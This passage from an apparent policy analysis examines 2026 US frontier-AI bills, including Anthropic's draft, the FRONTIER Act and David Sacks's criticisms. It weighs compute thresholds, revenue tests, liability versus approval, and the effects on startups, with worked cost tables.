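Sacks's first objection was to the threshold in Anthropic's draft. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprinted, he accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Falling computing prices support part of this warning. If the price halves every two years, the cost of 10^25 FLOPs will fall from about $14 million to $3.5 million by 2030, which many startups could afford.

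Most startups will still have no reason to train a large model. The draft's definition of a frontier model is a bigger danger to them, because it adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning". If a ten-person company adapts a published model, the combined total might exceed the threshold, and a court might treat the company as having trained a frontier model. On that reading, Sacks's warning would come true much sooner than falling prices alone suggest. The FRONTIER Act has similar wording and the same weakness, though fewer published models exceed its higher threshold. California avoided the problem by counting only the computing that the company itself uses, and Congress could do the same.

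Even a small company covered by the draft would not bear its main costs, because the draft requires safety plans and paid evaluations only from the biggest laboratories. Sacks has a better case that Congress might extend those duties to smaller companies later, once the law named them as frontier developers.

Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic did try to shape its own regulation by writing a bill and taking it to congressional offices. But the leaked draft does more to protect large developers from the government than from startups. Safety advocates attacked it for making models harder to block and evaluators too easy to satisfy, and those weaknesses would help Anthropic's rivals too. Only the 10^25 threshold clearly favours incumbents over small developers, and Anthropic's published framework had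 avoided that effect by adding the money tests.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected their requests for relief from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. The cartel warning is reasonable, because companies that are legally allowed to agree to delay their models could also agree on prices. But an agreement that slowed only the leading companies would help startups catch up. The agreement would hurt startups if the leaders also persuaded Congress to impose the same delay on everyone.

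### A startup that trains at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs

Suppose a startup trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the computing costs about $28 million. The startup has $10 million in yearly revenue and spends well under $1 billion a year.

| Proposal | What the startup would have to do |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No transparency reporting, according to a sponsor's office |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing, because the model used a fifth of the threshold amount |
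| Anthropic's framework | Nothing, because the startup fails both money tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Accept the status of frontier developer, but without the duties reserved for the biggest laboratories |
| Amodei's outline | Nothing, if Congress defines a frontier laboratory as Anthropic's framework does |

Only Anthropic's draft clearly covers this startup. The founders would need a lawyer to work out their obligations. A court might be able to suspend their model, but the department would first have to show a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

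If the startup succeeded and trained a model five times as large, that model would cost about $139 million to train and come close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Above the threshold, the startup would have to submit the short report and could face an emergency order. It would need a safety plan and an audit only after spending $1 billion in three years, an average of almost $28 million a month, and a company spending that much can afford an auditor.

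Publishing the weights would not change any of the results under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's framework, since neither exempts open-weight developers. The rules would not apply to the startup because it is small.

### Thresholds that rise over time

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors partly anticipated Sacks's complaint. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to consider raising them at least every two years. Any change would need 180 days' notice. The agency therefore couldn't lower the thresholds to cover more startups, but if it left them unchanged as computing got cheaper, more startups could cross them.

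Congress could avoid relying on an official by writing the increase into the law, but the size of that increase would matter a great deal. The table shows the cost of training a model at the threshold. It assumes that the price of computing halves every two years and that the computing used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate a16z cited in 2024.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
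|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOPs | $14 million | $7 million | $3.5 million |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOPs | $139 million | $69 million | $35 million |
| Doubling every two years from 10^26 | $139 million | $139 million | $139 million |
| Growing with the leading models from 10^26 | $139 million | $1.2 billion | $9.8 billion |

Doubling the threshold every two years would exempt companies that could not afford a $139 million training run. Raising it in step with the leading models would exempt even very rich companies, but by 2030 the law would not cover models trained with up to 280 times as much computing as today's threshold. Many of those models would be far more capable than the ones that alarmed officials in 2026.

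The FRONTIER Act's threshold can only rise, so if better methods let someone build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, the under secretary could not lower it to cover that model. Anthropic's framework suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, with an annual review of who is covered. Such a threshold, like the one Altman preferred in 2023, would address the danger more directly but would also cover some companies with little money.

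Adding a revenue or spending test to a compute threshold reliably spares small companies, even if chip prices change. Anthropic's version applies to companies that meet either the revenue or the spending test, so it also covers a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act's version requires both, and would leave that laboratory in its lightest tier. But no financial test can identify a dangerous model made by a company with little money. Congress could use financial tests to decide who must produce plans and undergo audits, which cost the most, and base emergency powers only on the danger.

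### Liability instead of approval

Sacks's alternative to approval is product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. This appeals to startups because they could release a model without filing forms or waiting for approval, and would pay no damages if the model never hurt anyone.

Suppose the example startup had to choose between a fixed 30-day review, costing $20 million in spending while it waited, and a risk of lawsuits that could take all of its $300 million:

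break-even chance of ruin = cost of review ÷ capital at risk = 20 ÷ 300 ≈ 7%

If lawsuits had less than a 7% chance of destroying the company, they would cost it less on average than the review. For most startups the chance is probably much lower. An investor with shares in thirty startups has even more reason to accept the risk, because if one is ruined, the investor loses only that stake. The founder would lose the whole company, and may prefer the known delay of a review.

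Part of the saving would come at the expense of disaster victims, though, since a startup cannot pay out more than it owns.

Liability is also less predictable than its supporters suggest. Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Insurance could spread the cost, but insurers have little history to base prices on. American product liability is mostly state law, so a startup could face different standards in different states. Perault of a16z had made such variation his main argument against state AI laws.

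Sacks's proposal is hard to reconcile with what other investors have said about lawsuits. a16z opposed the new liability in SB 1047, Engine opposed making developers liable for what users do, and Perault wanted the law to punish the person who misuses a tool, not its maker. These positions are compatible with Sacks's proposal only if product liability stays limited to defects and excludes deliberate misuse. But product liability would then do little about a criminal who makes a weapon using a model that works as designed.

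Constantin presents Europe as having already chosen liability. From December 9, 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. But the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, so Europe's experience will not show whether liability works alone.

The American proposals take the same approach. Anthropic's framework would give a developer no immunity for complying, and Cimino says its draft preserves state liability law. Neither matches Sacks's description of an approval process that supersedes product liability. The FRONTIER Act protects outside verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits. A startup could therefore be sued with or without a review. A review could still help by producing evidence that the startup had been careful and giving insurers a basis for setting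 a premium. If Congress also limited damages for companies that passed, startups would gain certainty, but victims would bear more of the cost when a test missed something.

### What startup groups have asked for

The FRONTIER Act meets only some of the investors' earlier demands. a16z wanted Congress to take charge of rules on building models, and the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Perault preferred revenue tests to compute thresholds, and the bill uses both. But the bill goes beyond a16z's 2025 roadmap, which included neither mandatory audits nor a power to halt a model.

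The bill's requirements for hearings, time limits and written reasons come closer to the predictable process Engine asked for in June than anything the White House has published. Y Combinator and a16z both signed the July letter on open models, so they have an obvious reason to object to the bill's lack of an open-weight exemption. The bill would change little for the many startups that sell AI products but don't train large models, because states could still regulate how companies use AI.

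### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but as of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since its referral to two House committees on July 23. If it doesn't pass before January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, people on Capitol Hill told Semafor that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one planned in the Senate by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

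Democrats won both houses in November (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*) and will control the agenda from January. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that a strict law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so any bill will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

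The audits have the best chance of being signed into law, because Trump's September accord with six large companies already includes them and suggests that Congress might legislate such steps. The clause forbidding officials to bypass the emergency procedure would do more than any other part of the FRONTIER Act to protect startups from a repeat of June, but it may be harder to enact because it would take away a power that Trump's officials have just used.
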